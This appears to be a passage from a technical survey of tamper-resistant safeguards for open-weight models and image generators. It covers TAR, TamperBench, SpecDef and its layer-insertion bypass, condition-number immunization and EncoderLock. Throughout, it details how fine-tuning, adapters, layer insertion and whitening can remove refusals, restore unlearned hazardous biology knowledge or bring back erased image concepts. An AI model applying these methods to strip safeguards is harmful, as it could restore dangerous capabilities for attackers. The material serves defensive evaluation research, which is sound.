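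### Outside tests of TAR

The MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025) attacked TAR with both full fine-tuning and adapters. Models defended with TAR resisted better than models without safeguards, but the same attack could succeed from some initializations and fail from others. This inconsistency is the thesis's main finding, and it does not show that full fine-tuning succeeded where adapters failed, or the reverse.

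Variation of this kind favours the attacker, who can keep trying and needs only one success. If an attack works one time in five, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. An average score of 40% over three runs can hide a successful attack, since two runs may have failed at 25% while one reached 70%, the undefended model's score. Developers should therefore report the attacker's best run as well as the average.

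In the tests by Che and colleagues, where TAR's score rose only to 36%, neither adapters nor full fine-tuning recovered much. Adapters did much better in TAR's own tests, perhaps because Che and colleagues used much shorter attacks, which also had to repair the model's lost fluency. The defended model scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of written conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

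Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to produce 65 models, taken from different stages of training. They attacked each model in 11 ways, from rewritten prompts to full fine-tuning. Neither adapters nor full fine-tuning was consistently stronger, but the better of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The success of one was also a poor predictor of the success of the other, so an evaluator who runs only one can miss a vulnerability that the other would expose.

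Full fine-tuning gives the most informative result on whether the models retained knowledge. For six of the eight methods, a single update on harmless biology papers raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points. One update cannot teach a model that much biology, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights.

Che and colleagues' results also bear on whether a safeguard should itself be an adapter. Suppose a developer suppresses a capability by adding a rank-16 product DC to a weight matrix. An attacker's adapter of the same rank can undo this exactly if training finds the solution BA = −DC. If the developer's change has full rank, a rank-16 adapter can cancel only part of it.

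Three of the eight methods used adapters to install the safeguard. After the best tampering attack on each method, these three had the highest scores, between 66% and 71%, while the other five scored between 36% and 65%. With so few methods this may be a coincidence, and the best attack on each may not have used an adapter.

### TamperBench and the effect of searching for settings

Most of these tests used a few fixed attack settings, which may not suit a particular model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for good settings instead. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 configurations for nearly every pairing of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, by no more than 10%.

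TamperBench scores a model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, accounting for how specific and convincing the answers are. These experiments cover safeguards that make a model refuse, so they do not test whether unlearned knowledge returns.

Averaged over the 21 models, full fine-tuning scored 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. Jailbreak-tuning, an attack that also trains an adapter but adds a jailbreak prompt to the training examples, scored 0.84 and was the strongest attack on 14 models. Its small advantage over ordinary LoRA presumably comes from the training examples, since both attacks train an adapter. When attackers tune their settings, training all the weights seems to offer almost no advantage over training an adapter for removing refusals.

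Adapters worked on larger models too. LoRA scored 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

Soft prompts had comparatively mild effects on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But they were the only attack for which Hossain and colleagues did not search for better settings, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as fine-tuning. Although a soft prompt has few parameters, training it still requires running the whole model many times.

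The search changed the conclusions about several defences. Booster trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning gains little. After Hossain and colleagues tuned it against a deliberately weakened adapter attack, it lowered that attack's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength adapter attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of Booster and TAR in this comparison, tuned or not.

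This fits a pattern that Casper and colleagues had found. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences have withstood only several hundred in tests by other teams.

The refusal version of TAR that its developers released resisted attacks somewhat better, lowering the worst score across all attacks by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but it still scored only 24% when the grader ignored format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered the average score across harmful attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

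Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model complies with dangerous requests but may be too damaged to give useful help. Searching only for the highest harmfulness score can therefore exaggerate the threat from an attack.

### Adapters on image generators with erased concepts

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, tested adapters on nine erasure methods for Stable Diffusion. Their attack, MemoRa, starts with a few pictures of the erased concept, such as parachutes. It runs the model's denoising process backwards to estimate the noise from which each picture could have come, and blends these noise patterns to generate more training pictures. It then trains a LoRA adapter on the enlarged set. They measured success by the share of the lost ability that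 returned:

recovery = (score after attack − score after erasure) ÷ (original score − score after erasure)

Models defended with ESD, which fine-tunes the model to steer away from a concept's name, recovered 81% of the lost ability for parachutes, 72% for churches and 49% for garbage trucks. With AdvUnlearn, which trains against prompts designed to bring the concept back, recovery was 4%, 18% and 8%. With a third method, SH, it was 2% or less for all three concepts.

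Polowczyk and colleagues call the easily reversed cases short-term forgetting and the others long-term forgetting. In their view, ESD mostly disconnects a concept from its name, as in the second version of the linear model above, while AdvUnlearn replaces the concept itself. The same method can produce either kind of forgetting. With SalUn, the adapter recovered 85% of the lost ability to generate parachutes but only 8% for nudity.

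Their nudity tests are the best check on this distinction because they also used a prompt search, which looks for text that makes the model produce nudity. The table gives the share of test prompts that produced nudity, which was 100% for the original model.

| Erasure method | No attack | Adapter | Prompt search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 54.9% | 81.0% | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| ESD | 20.4% | 68.3% | 73.2% | 91.6% |
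| MACE | 9.2% | 24.7% | 69.0% | 78.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7% | 24.7% | 21.8% | 62.0% |
| SalUn | 1.4% | 9.2% | 18.3% | 54.9% |
| ED | 0.0% | 7.0% | 2.1% | 47.2% |
| SH | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 9.2% |

Neither attack alone got above 25% on AdvUnlearn, but together they reached 62%. On ED, they reached 7% and 2% separately and 47% together. An adapter failing on its own is therefore weak evidence of deep erasure. A simpler explanation for AdvUnlearn is also that the adapter was in a different component from the safeguard, since AdvUnlearn changes the part of the generator that processes the prompt, while MemoRa trains the part that removes noise.

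Only SH resisted both attacks, apparently by ruining the model's ability to generate images. Its FID, a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, was 129, compared with 17 for the original model. ED's FID was even worse at 233, but the adapter reduced it to 59, so part of ED's recovery came from repairing the model's general ability to generate images.

Polowczyk and colleagues also looked for signs that the adapter was reviving old knowledge rather than teaching it again from scratch. In the ESD model, an adapter trained only on pictures of nude men restored female nudity to about its original level, so the adapter was probably not just copying its training pictures. But a model that had never seen nudity might also have generalized from men to women using its other knowledge of bodies, and the test didn't include such a model as a control.

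The adapter is also much faster to use than a prompt search. It needs training only once, for about 15 minutes, and the model then generates pictures at normal speed. Searching for a prompt took 5 to 12 minutes for each parachute picture.

### IMMA and GIFT

Because adapters undo many kinds of erasure, some developers immunize image generators instead, so that later training on a chosen concept works poorly. IMMA, an early method of this kind, simulates attackers who fine-tune the model on the concept, much as TAR does. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen et al., 2025) reports that IMMA works against LoRA, textual inversion and DreamBooth (a way of fine-tuning a generator on a particular subject), but badly damages the model's ability to draw and learn unrelated things.

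Their own method, GIFT, alternates between two updates. The first lowers the loss L_P on safe pictures. The second lowers an immunization loss L_I by making the model worse at the unwanted concept and pushing its intermediate features for that concept towards random noise. The second update changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. If α_P and α_I are the two learning rates, the combined change in those layers is approximately

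−α_P∇L_P − α_I∇L_I + α_P α_I ∇²L_I ∇L_P

The last term arises because the second update starts from weights the first has already changed. Abdalla and colleagues argue that this term helps the two goals coexist. But any two alternating updates produce a similar term, so the derivation alone cannot show that the term protects safe concepts.

Unlike IMMA and TAR, GIFT does not simulate an attack, so its protection is not tied to a particular way of training. This could help against components the developer did not anticipate.

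Abdalla and colleagues compared the methods on the style of Van Gogh. After ESD had erased the style, the model relearned it almost at once and could apply it to new subjects such as cats. A model immunized with IMMA produced only noise when fine-tuned. GIFT blocked the style for some time, but the model then began to produce pictures much like the Van Gogh paintings in the attacker's training set, whatever the prompt asked for, so the attacker could not get a cat in his style.

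On 26 everyday objects, GIFT was generally less resistant than IMMA but more resistant than an undefended model, and it preserved unrelated abilities much better than IMMA. These attacks used DreamBooth, which in its standard form updates the generator's own weights, so the comparison does not test how well GIFT protects objects against adapters. Rescaling the weights as Li, Wang and colleagues did might also weaken GIFT.

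## Inserting extra layers to undo defences that slow training

Defences that work only by slowing training provide the clearest case of an added part succeeding where full fine-tuning fails. Rosati and colleagues designed one such defence, SpecDef, which inflates singular values (*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*). They also proved that inserting extra layers lets an attacker undo any defence that only slows training.

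### Why high curvature forces small steps

Suppose a model has one weight w and the loss ½cw², where c is the curvature. The gradient is cw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w_new = (1 − ηc)·w

At η = 1/c, a single step reaches the minimum. Between 1/c and 2/c, w overshoots the minimum but still gets closer to it with each step. Above 2/c, w moves farther away with each step, and training diverges.

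High curvature doesn't slow training here, because the attacker can choose a smaller η and still finish in one step. Training slows when two weights with very different curvatures share a learning rate. If the curvatures are 1,000,000 and 1, the attacker has to keep η below 0.000002 or the first weight diverges. At η = 0.000001, each step shrinks the second weight by a millionth of its value, so it takes about 4.6 million steps to bring it down to 1% of where it started. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so rounding can erase very small updates.

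Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow an attacker and rejected both. One is to trap the model in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to training. The other is to move the weights far from any that do well on the harmful task, but a pretrained model usually starts close to such weights.

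The ratio between the largest and smallest curvature also appears in a newer unlearning method. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure delay by adding up the excess loss on the forget set during relearning. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that this delay is at most the curvature ratio times the initial excess loss. This is an upper limit, so a large ratio allows a long delay but doesn't guarantee one. The step counts that Rosati and colleagues derive from curvature have the same weakness. They are also upper limits, and a particular attack may need far fewer steps.

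### How SpecDef works

Any weight matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ stretches each direction by a singular value. SpecDef multiplies the largest few by a factor α, which turns Σ into Σ′ and W into W′ = UΣ′Vᵀ. The compensating layer C comes directly after W′:

C = UΣ(Σ′)⁻¹Uᵀ

Because UᵀU is the identity, CW′ = UΣVᵀ = W, and the model's outputs stay the same.

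Take a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and leaves the other alone, and let α be 1,000.

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix W | 3 | 1 |
| Inflated matrix W′ | 3,000 | 1 |
| Compensating layer C | 0.001 | 1 |
| Product CW′ | 3 | 1 |

If training changes the 0.001 in C by 0.0001, the product changes by 0.3, because W′ multiplies the change by 3,000. The gradient for that entry is also 3,000 times as large as the gradient for the matching entry of W. A step of plain gradient descent on C therefore moves the product 9 million times as far as a step on W at the same learning rate. Optimizers in the Adam family, which are usually used for language models, rescale gradients to similar sizes, but this removes only one of the two factors of 3,000.

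A developer applies SpecDef once, before release. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds. Rosati and colleagues inflated the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers in their main language-model tests. Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with α at one billion.

### Ten earlier defences at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues defeated ten earlier defences with ordinary fine-tuning. Nine were unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the tenth was O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model. Each attack trained the model on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and tested it on 255 others. Each run stopped when accuracy passed 60%, the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, or training reached 510 steps.

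The table shows five of the ten, with an undefended model and SpecDef for comparison. GradDiff and ELM are unlearning methods. The filtered model was tested only at the higher rates, so its "lowest rate" is the second highest of the five.

| Model | Before attack | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% after 120 steps | 67.1% after 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 | 65.1% after 23 |
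| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 | 61.8% after 66 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 44.4% after 510 | 62.4% after 50 |
| Filtered pretraining | 40.8% | 47.6% after 510 | 61.8% after 126 |
| Undefended | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 | 60.9% after 10 |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20.4% | Diverged by step 10 | Diverged by step 10 |

At the lowest rate, seven of the nine unlearned models failed to reach 60% in 510 steps, so testing only at that rate would have made them look resistant. At the highest rate, all nine reached 60% in 20 to 66 steps.

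These results show that the defended models are still easy to train, but are poor evidence that the models had kept the hazardous knowledge. The 60% target is higher than the roughly 51% the original model scored on the held-out questions, and the attacker trained on questions from the same benchmark. Some of the gain must therefore come from new facts or practice with this type of question.

### SpecDef under the same attacks

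Every SpecDef run diverged at all five learning rates when α was 10,000. Accuracy ended between 17% and 20%. Rosati and colleagues count divergence as a success for the defence because the attacker ends up with a broken model. But the attacker still has the released copy and can start again with different settings.

Smaller multipliers gave weaker protection. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, accuracy averaged 42.4%, and some runs did not diverge. The multiplier a developer needs also depends on the task. When the attack aimed to remove refusals, some runs still did not diverge at 10,000, and every run diverged at every learning rate only at one million.

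Rosati and colleagues tried three optimizers that adjust for curvature against SpecDef, and all eventually diverged. Sophia did so at a multiplier of 1,000, AdaHessian at 10,000 and Muon at 100,000. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature of each weight separately, but SpecDef creates its highest curvature between weights in different layers. In the example above, the effect of changing C depends on what the layers before it send through W′. A moderate multiplier can help the attacker. At one learning rate, Muon reached 60% after 140 steps with α at 1,000, compared with 316 steps without SpecDef.

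A similar effect is clearer in the image tests. Rosati and colleagues used adapters to bring back Van Gogh's style in a version of Stable Diffusion that had unlearned it. With α at 10,000, SpecDef prevented the recovery at the three highest of five learning rates. At the two lowest, the style came back about as fully as in an undefended model. SpecDef makes each step larger, so it seems to have lowered the useful range of learning rates rather than removed it. Once α reached one million, SpecDef prevented recovery at all five rates.

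### The layer-insertion theorem

The attacker can use the developer's own trick in reverse. If a matrix has a singular value s, the attacker can replace the matrix with two consecutive ones whose singular values in that direction are r and s/r. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at r = √s. With k matrices, each gets s^(1/k). For a square matrix, one way to do this is

W = (UΣ^(1/k)Uᵀ) ··· (UΣ^(1/k)Uᵀ)(UΣ^(1/k)Vᵀ)

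with k factors in all. Every Uᵀ cancels the U that follows it, which leaves UΣVᵀ. The outputs do not change.

Let n be the number of weight matrices in the network and M the largest singular value in any of them. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to M^(1/k) by inserting at most (k − 1)n linear layers. If M is 10⁹ and k is 3, the attacker inserts at most two layers for each original one, and the largest singular value falls to 1,000.

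A developer can easily square M by choosing a larger multiplier. If M goes from 10⁹ to 10¹⁸, the attacker needs six factors per matrix instead of three to get back to 1,000. The number of factors grows with the logarithm of M, so even an enormous multiplier requires only a moderate number of extra layers.

### Testing the attack

Rosati and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had undergone unlearning, with SpecDef applied to a single layer, and kept the learning rate fixed. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

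| Layers inserted | No SpecDef | α = 10⁵ | α = 10⁶ | α = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 16%, diverged | 15%, diverged | 18%, diverged |
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 21%, diverged | 17%, diverged |
| 2 | 64% | 61% | 60% | 17%, diverged |
| 3 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

Training worked whenever α^(1/k) was 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. With a multiplier of a billion, two inserted layers reduce this factor only to 1,000, and training failed. A third layer reduces it to about 178, and the model then reached 61% in 30 steps. The pattern is very regular, though Rosati and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs.

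When SpecDef covers a single layer, the inserted layers make the model only slightly larger. If the layer's matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, three more of the same size add about 50 million weights, or 0.6% of the model.

The overhead rises steeply when the developer applies the defence to every layer. Rosati and colleagues did this with SpecDef on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, and the compensating layers alone increased the model from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 then required about four times as many parameters, and undoing one million about six times as many. For ten million, they report a tenfold increase, but their total of 4.99 billion parameters is only 5.7 times 876 million. At that size, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

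A network with one inflated layer can tolerate a singular value of a few hundred. When every layer is inflated, the effects multiply, so the attacker has to reduce each layer's singular value much further. Long chains of inserted layers can also make gradients explode, which Rosati and colleagues saw only in this experiment.

A consumer graphics card can supply 9.30 GB of memory, but an 8-billion-parameter model that grew by the same proportion would have about 110 billion parameters and need far more expensive hardware to train. The attacker needs the larger model only during training. The inserted layers are linear, with nothing between them, so the attacker can multiply each chain back into one matrix afterwards.

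An attacker can undo SpecDef itself more easily than by inserting layers. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying C and W′ together would restore W and remove the defence with no extra parameters. They did not try to disguise the pair, because layer insertion would work even if they did. The theorem therefore puts an upper limit on how hard any defence of this type can be to undo, and a particular defence may be much easier to undo.

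### Which defences the theorem covers

A network's curvature depends on its inputs, activation functions and weights. Rosati and colleagues assume that inputs are limited in size and that activation functions have limited slopes and do not bend too sharply, which is roughly true of most common networks. Under these assumptions, only the weights can raise curvature without limit, so any defence that relies on extreme curvature has to put large singular values in the weights, where the attacker can split them up. The proof is for simple feed-forward networks, and extending it to language models requires some further technical assumptions.

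Rosati and colleagues sometimes describe the result more broadly, as ruling out any method that maximizes the time harmful training takes. Their own measurements do not support this. None of the earlier defences they examined had a singular value above about 15, and the defended models' weights looked much like the undefended model's, so splitting large singular values can't explain why those defences failed. The theorem also does not cover a model that relearns slowly because it lacks the knowledge.

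Rosati and colleagues explain the earlier defences differently, proposing that harmful training data pushes the weights in directions where the loss is nearly flat. To test this, they used SpecDef as an attack, with a small multiplier meant to make those directions steeper. An RMU model that had not reached 60% after 510 steps now reached it in 23, and a model defended with RepNoise, which pushes features on harmful text towards noise, reached it in 26. But the same change also cut the undefended model's time from 100 steps to 20. A small multiplier acts partly like a higher learning rate, which had already defeated these defences, so the test is weak evidence for the flat-direction explanation.

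In a later paper, Rosati and colleagues derive a more general limit. Suppose a developer guarantees a minimum number of training steps based on a property that function-preserving changes don't affect, such as how much information the outputs contain. The guarantee must then hold for every version of the model that such changes can produce, including the one that trains fastest. If an attacker can easily reach that version, as with query-key rescaling in language models, a slow start in the released version offers little security.

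### Preventing accidents and stopping attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety from security. They use "safety" to mean preventing harm that nobody is trying to cause, such as when a user's ordinary fine-tuning happens to weaken a model's refusals, and "security" to mean stopping someone who is trying to remove the safeguard. They recommend slowing training only for safety, because a skilled attacker with enough computing power, such as a state weapons programme, can undo the slowdown.

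Even as a safety measure, SpecDef has a serious drawback. It slows training on every kind of data, so a hospital adapting the model to its own records would face the same obstacle as someone training it on pathogens. It prevents fine-tuning accidents largely by obstructing all fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to release a model's weights.

An earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presented this as a feature. It described the method as a lock on all further training and compared it to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and music. People can often break such locks, but some laws forbid it. On this view, a training lock could be useful even if experts could open it, because it would stop casual users and show that anyone who got past it had done so deliberately.

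Slowing training can also strengthen other defences. On a model unlearned with GradDiff, a multiplier of 1,000 made every run diverge at every learning rate, while on the ELM model some runs at the lowest rate did not diverge. An attacker who finds the changed layers could still undo SpecDef and then deal with the unlearning separately.

### Why a new readout is unaffected

An attacker who trains only a new readout does not need to insert any layers. Let u be the vector that enters a layer changed by SpecDef. The features that come out of the compensating layer are

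z = CW′u = Wu

which is exactly what the original layer produced. Suppose the attacker freezes everything up to this point and trains a linear probe P on z. If p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of the usual classification loss is

∂loss/∂P = (p − y)zᵀ

The predictions p depend only on P and z, not on α. With the same starting weights and data, the probe takes the same steps whether α is 1 or a billion. The curvature that limits its learning rate also depends only on p and z, so α does not change it either.

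The attacker has to take the features from after the compensating layer. In the earlier example, an input of (1, 1) becomes (3,000, 1) between the two layers and (3, 1) after both. Training a probe on the features between the two layers would run into the highly uneven curvature that SpecDef creates.

Rosati and colleagues state in their later paper the general rule that if a function-preserving change affects only frozen weights, and the loss depends on the trained part exactly as before, then the gradient for the trained part does not change. The rule applies to more than readouts. An attacker could freeze each inflated matrix and its compensating layer, then reset or fine-tune the layers around them. Those layers interact only with the product CW′, which equals W.

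The proof that SpecDef raises curvature does not account for this. It uses the curvature between a layer before the changed pair and a layer after it, which stays the same because it depends only on the product of the two changed matrices. Curvature does increase, but only when the attacker trains one of those two matrices. The paper's numerical check measures the curvature involving the inserted layer, which rises with the multiplier.

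The published attacks train whole models or adapters, so nobody seems to have tested the prediction about readouts directly, but results from adapters on image generators give it some support. With α at 10,000 and SpecDef on only one of 48 attention matrices, the adapters restored nudity as fully as in an unprotected model, with 313 detections against 311. There were no detections when SpecDef was on all 48, presumably because the adapters could no longer avoid the changed matrices.

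A test on the 20-billion-parameter model is harder to interpret, because adapters in three of its layers diverged with α at 10,000. If those adapters were on matrices that SpecDef had not changed, the gradients should have been the same as before, and rounding errors would be the most likely cause of the divergence. Multiplying some numbers by 10,000 and shrinking them again loses precision, so the exact argument may fail when the multiplier is very large.

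## Defences that make features hard for a new readout to use

Some defences, unlike SpecDef, change the features that reach a new readout. Condition-number immunization keeps the information needed for the unwanted task but arranges the features so that a readout trained by gradient descent learns that task slowly. EncoderLock is designed to remove anything from the features that a readout could use for that task.

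### Why a probe can learn slowly

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyse a backbone that is a single square matrix θ. The attacker freezes θ and fits a linear probe w by least squares. With the attacker's inputs stacked in a matrix X and the targets in Y, the loss is

L(w) = ½‖Xθw − Y‖²

Its gradient is θᵀXᵀ(Xθw − Y). Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature in every direction:

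H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

The attacker's data determine K, but the developer chooses θ and can use it to make the condition number of H large.

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if it meets three requirements. On the harmful task, the condition number must be much larger with θ than on the raw inputs. On the permitted task, the condition number must be no larger with θ than on the raw inputs. The model must also still do well on the permitted task.

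Suppose K is the identity matrix and θ = diag(1, 0.01), which shrinks the second feature a hundredfold. Then H = diag(1, 0.0001), and its condition number is 10,000. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent gets the first weight right in one step. Each step multiplies the error in the second weight by 0.9999, so halving that error takes about 6,900 steps. A learning rate above 2 would make the first weight diverge.

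### Getting around a slow probe

The attacker does not have to use gradient descent. Least squares has an exact solution, and if θ and K are invertible it is

w = θ⁻¹K⁻¹XᵀY

The probe's predictions are then Xθw = XK⁻¹XᵀY. θ cancels out, so the predictions are the same as without immunization. Zheng and colleagues point out that an invertible θ need not reduce accuracy on the permitted task, but by the same algebra it does not reduce accuracy on the harmful task either.

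An attacker can also rescale the features before training. In the example, dividing each feature by its typical size multiplies the second by 100 and brings the condition number back to 1. If the shrunken direction is a mixture of several features, the attacker can find it from the features' covariance matrix and rescale along it, a standard step called whitening. For the 512 features of a ResNet-18, this takes less than a second on a laptop. A nearest-class-mean readout uses no gradient descent, but it should also be given whitened features, because a shrunken direction barely affects distances.

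Even plain gradient descent may be fast enough for an attacker. Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, has about 8,000 training photographs. Once the attacker has stored their features, an ordinary graphics card would take a few seconds to run 6,900 steps, each using the whole set. Slowing training is a much better defence when every step requires running a large language model.

A defence can stop every readout only if it removes information from the features. With θ = diag(1, 0), the second feature is zero for every input, and no readout can recover it. The condition number is a poor guide to this loss. Zheng and colleagues' definition ignores singular values of exactly zero, so the condition number falls from 10,000 to 1 when the information disappears.

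Limited precision can also destroy information. Suppose a backbone outputs x₁ + 0.01x₂ and x₁ − 0.01x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are both around 1. Their difference is 0.02x₂. A common 16-bit number format stores values between 1 and 2 in steps of about 0.001, so the attacker can recover x₂ to within about 5%. If the factor is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the difference is smaller than one step and rounding mostly erases it.

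However, an attacker who has the weights can run the model at higher precision. Zheng and colleagues' own experiments used 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 digits. The attacker can also delete any random noise the released code adds to the features. A shortage of labelled data is harder to overcome, because whitening also magnifies directions unrelated to the task, and a probe trained on few examples may fit those instead.

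### Training for a high condition number

Zheng and colleagues train θ on the sum of the ordinary loss on the permitted task and two regularizers, which are extra terms that penalize unwanted properties. For a matrix with singular values σ, the regularizers are

R_well = ½(σ_max² − average of σ²)

R_ill = 1 / [½(average of σ² − σ_min²)]

They apply R_well to the permitted task's Hessian. R_well is zero when all the Hessian's singular values are equal, so minimizing it makes the task easy to learn. They apply R_ill to the harmful task's Hessian. Minimizing R_ill pulls that Hessian's smallest singular value away from the rest.

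They prove that a small enough step on either term moves the condition number in the intended direction, but acknowledge that this may not hold when training combines the terms. R_ill also depends on scale. Doubling every singular value cuts R_ill to a quarter but leaves the condition number unchanged, so a fall in R_ill does not prove immunization.

The first test of immunization used house-price data, with predicting a property's lot size as the permitted task and predicting its sale price as the harmful one. Immunization raised the harmful task's condition number 18.9-fold and lowered the permitted task's by about the same factor. The main score, the relative immunization ratio, combines the two changes and came to 356. But an attacker faces only the 18.9-fold increase, because making the permitted task easier doesn't hinder the harmful one. On 90 pairs of handwritten-digit tasks, the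 ratio averaged 70, while the harmful task's condition number rose only 6.3-fold.

They then immunized two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The harmful task was either Stanford Cars or Country211, in which the network has to identify the country where a photograph was taken.

| Network and harmful task | Harmful condition number | Permitted condition number | ImageNet accuracy |
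|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet-18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

Probes learned the car models more slowly on the immunized networks, but the measured changes in condition number are far smaller than the factor of 10,000 in the example. The measurements are also rough, because Zheng and colleagues estimated each condition number from groups of 100 photographs. Each group can span at most 100 directions, while the networks have 512 or 768 features.

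The defence also leaves most of each network unchanged. Zheng and colleagues retrained only the last two convolutional blocks of the ResNet and the last block of the transformer. An attacker could place the readout before those blocks, where the features are the same as in the original network, but Zheng and colleagues only tested readouts placed after the last block.

### EncoderLock

*Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces EncoderLock, a defence for image encoders, the backbones that turn pictures into features. The paper assumes that the attacker can send in pictures and train any head on the returned features, but cannot see the encoder's weights. The attacker typically has about a tenth of the prohibited data. Attackers on open-weight models face fewer limits.

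When the developer has labelled examples of the prohibited task, EncoderLock works in rounds:

1. For each weight, compare the gradient of the loss on the prohibited data with the gradient on the permitted data. Select the weights with the largest ratios.
2. Adjust only the weights selected so far, to minimize L_S + log(1 + αL_S/L_T). L_S is the loss on the permitted data, L_T is the loss on the prohibited data and α sets the balance.
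3. Freeze the encoder and train a head on the prohibited data, starting from random weights.
4. If that head is still too accurate, start another round and train the encoder against it.

Step 1 limits the damage to the permitted task by choosing weights that matter little to it. The logarithm in step 2 also helps protect that task. Earlier methods rewarded a high loss on the prohibited data, and this reward could overwhelm the permitted loss once that loss was close to zero. Steps 3 and 4 are included because an encoder can make one particular head fail and still have features that a new head could use, as in the truck classifier with the flipped row.

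The second version needs only unlabelled pictures. It alters each picture slightly, for example by cropping it, and trains the encoder to stop giving two versions of the same prohibited picture similar features. Ding and colleagues argue that this version does not need the successive heads, because it blurs the features directly.

The third version needs only a description, such as "military vehicles". A language model writes prompts on the theme, and an image generator turns them into pictures. If two prompts produce pictures that are too similar, the language model rewrites the prompts. The developer then uses the pictures as unlabelled data.

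Ding and colleagues tested the labelled version on five sets of digit images, including scanned handwriting and photographs of house numbers. They permitted each set in turn and prohibited the other four. For the new heads, they retrained the networks' own dense output layers on the prohibited images. Across 40 combinations on two networks, these heads scored between 7.0% and 41.4% after locking, and 35 scored below 25%. Guessing would score 10%. Accuracy on the permitted digits fell by at most 3.5 points.

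Locking a ResNet-18 trained on house numbers lowered its accuracy on them only from 91.1% to 90.1%. A new head trained on its features to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST scored 94.7% before locking and 9.5% after. The second score is about chance, so the lock did far more than delay the new head's learning. But a linear classifier gets about 90% on MNIST from the raw pixels, so an attacker would do better without the locked encoder. A similar lock would be much more useful on harder tasks, where the attacker needs a pretrained encoder.

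The permitted and prohibited sets also contain the same ten digits, so the locked encoder still recognizes a 7 drawn in the permitted style. An attacker might therefore get past the lock by restyling a prohibited picture to look like a permitted one. This is an inference, but the results partly fit it. On both networks, the lock was weakest when computer-generated digits were permitted and house numbers, which look similar, were prohibited.

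### Changing the attacker's optimizer and data

Evaluations usually use an attack close to the one the developer had in mind. Li and colleagues, who weakened CLAMP by rescaling attention weights, tested less expected attacks by varying the attacker's data, training method and starting weights. They tested condition-number immunization, CLAMP, IMMA and MIMA, a version of IMMA that covers several concepts at once. They measured protection as the percentage by which the immunized model falls short of the original under the same attack. A negative figure means that the immunized model learned the harmful task better than the original did.

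For their classification tests, they trained a linear probe on a frozen ResNet-18 for 50 passes through the data. Besides Stanford Cars, they used image sets covering 101 kinds of dish, 102 kinds of flower and 196 vehicle models from internet photographs (VMMRdb). The table shows results for condition-number immunization, averaged over five points in training. SGD is ordinary gradient descent on small batches, with the best learning rate Li and colleagues found for each dataset. Adam gives each weight its own step size.

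| Dataset | Original, SGD | Immunized, SGD | Original, Adam | Immunized, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 28.3% | 22.7% | 35.6% | 30.4% |
| Food-101 | 47.7% | 45.5% | 49.6% | 48.1% |
| Flowers-102 | 75.2% | 71.2% | 78.6% | 77.8% |
| VMMRdb | 11.7% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.6% |

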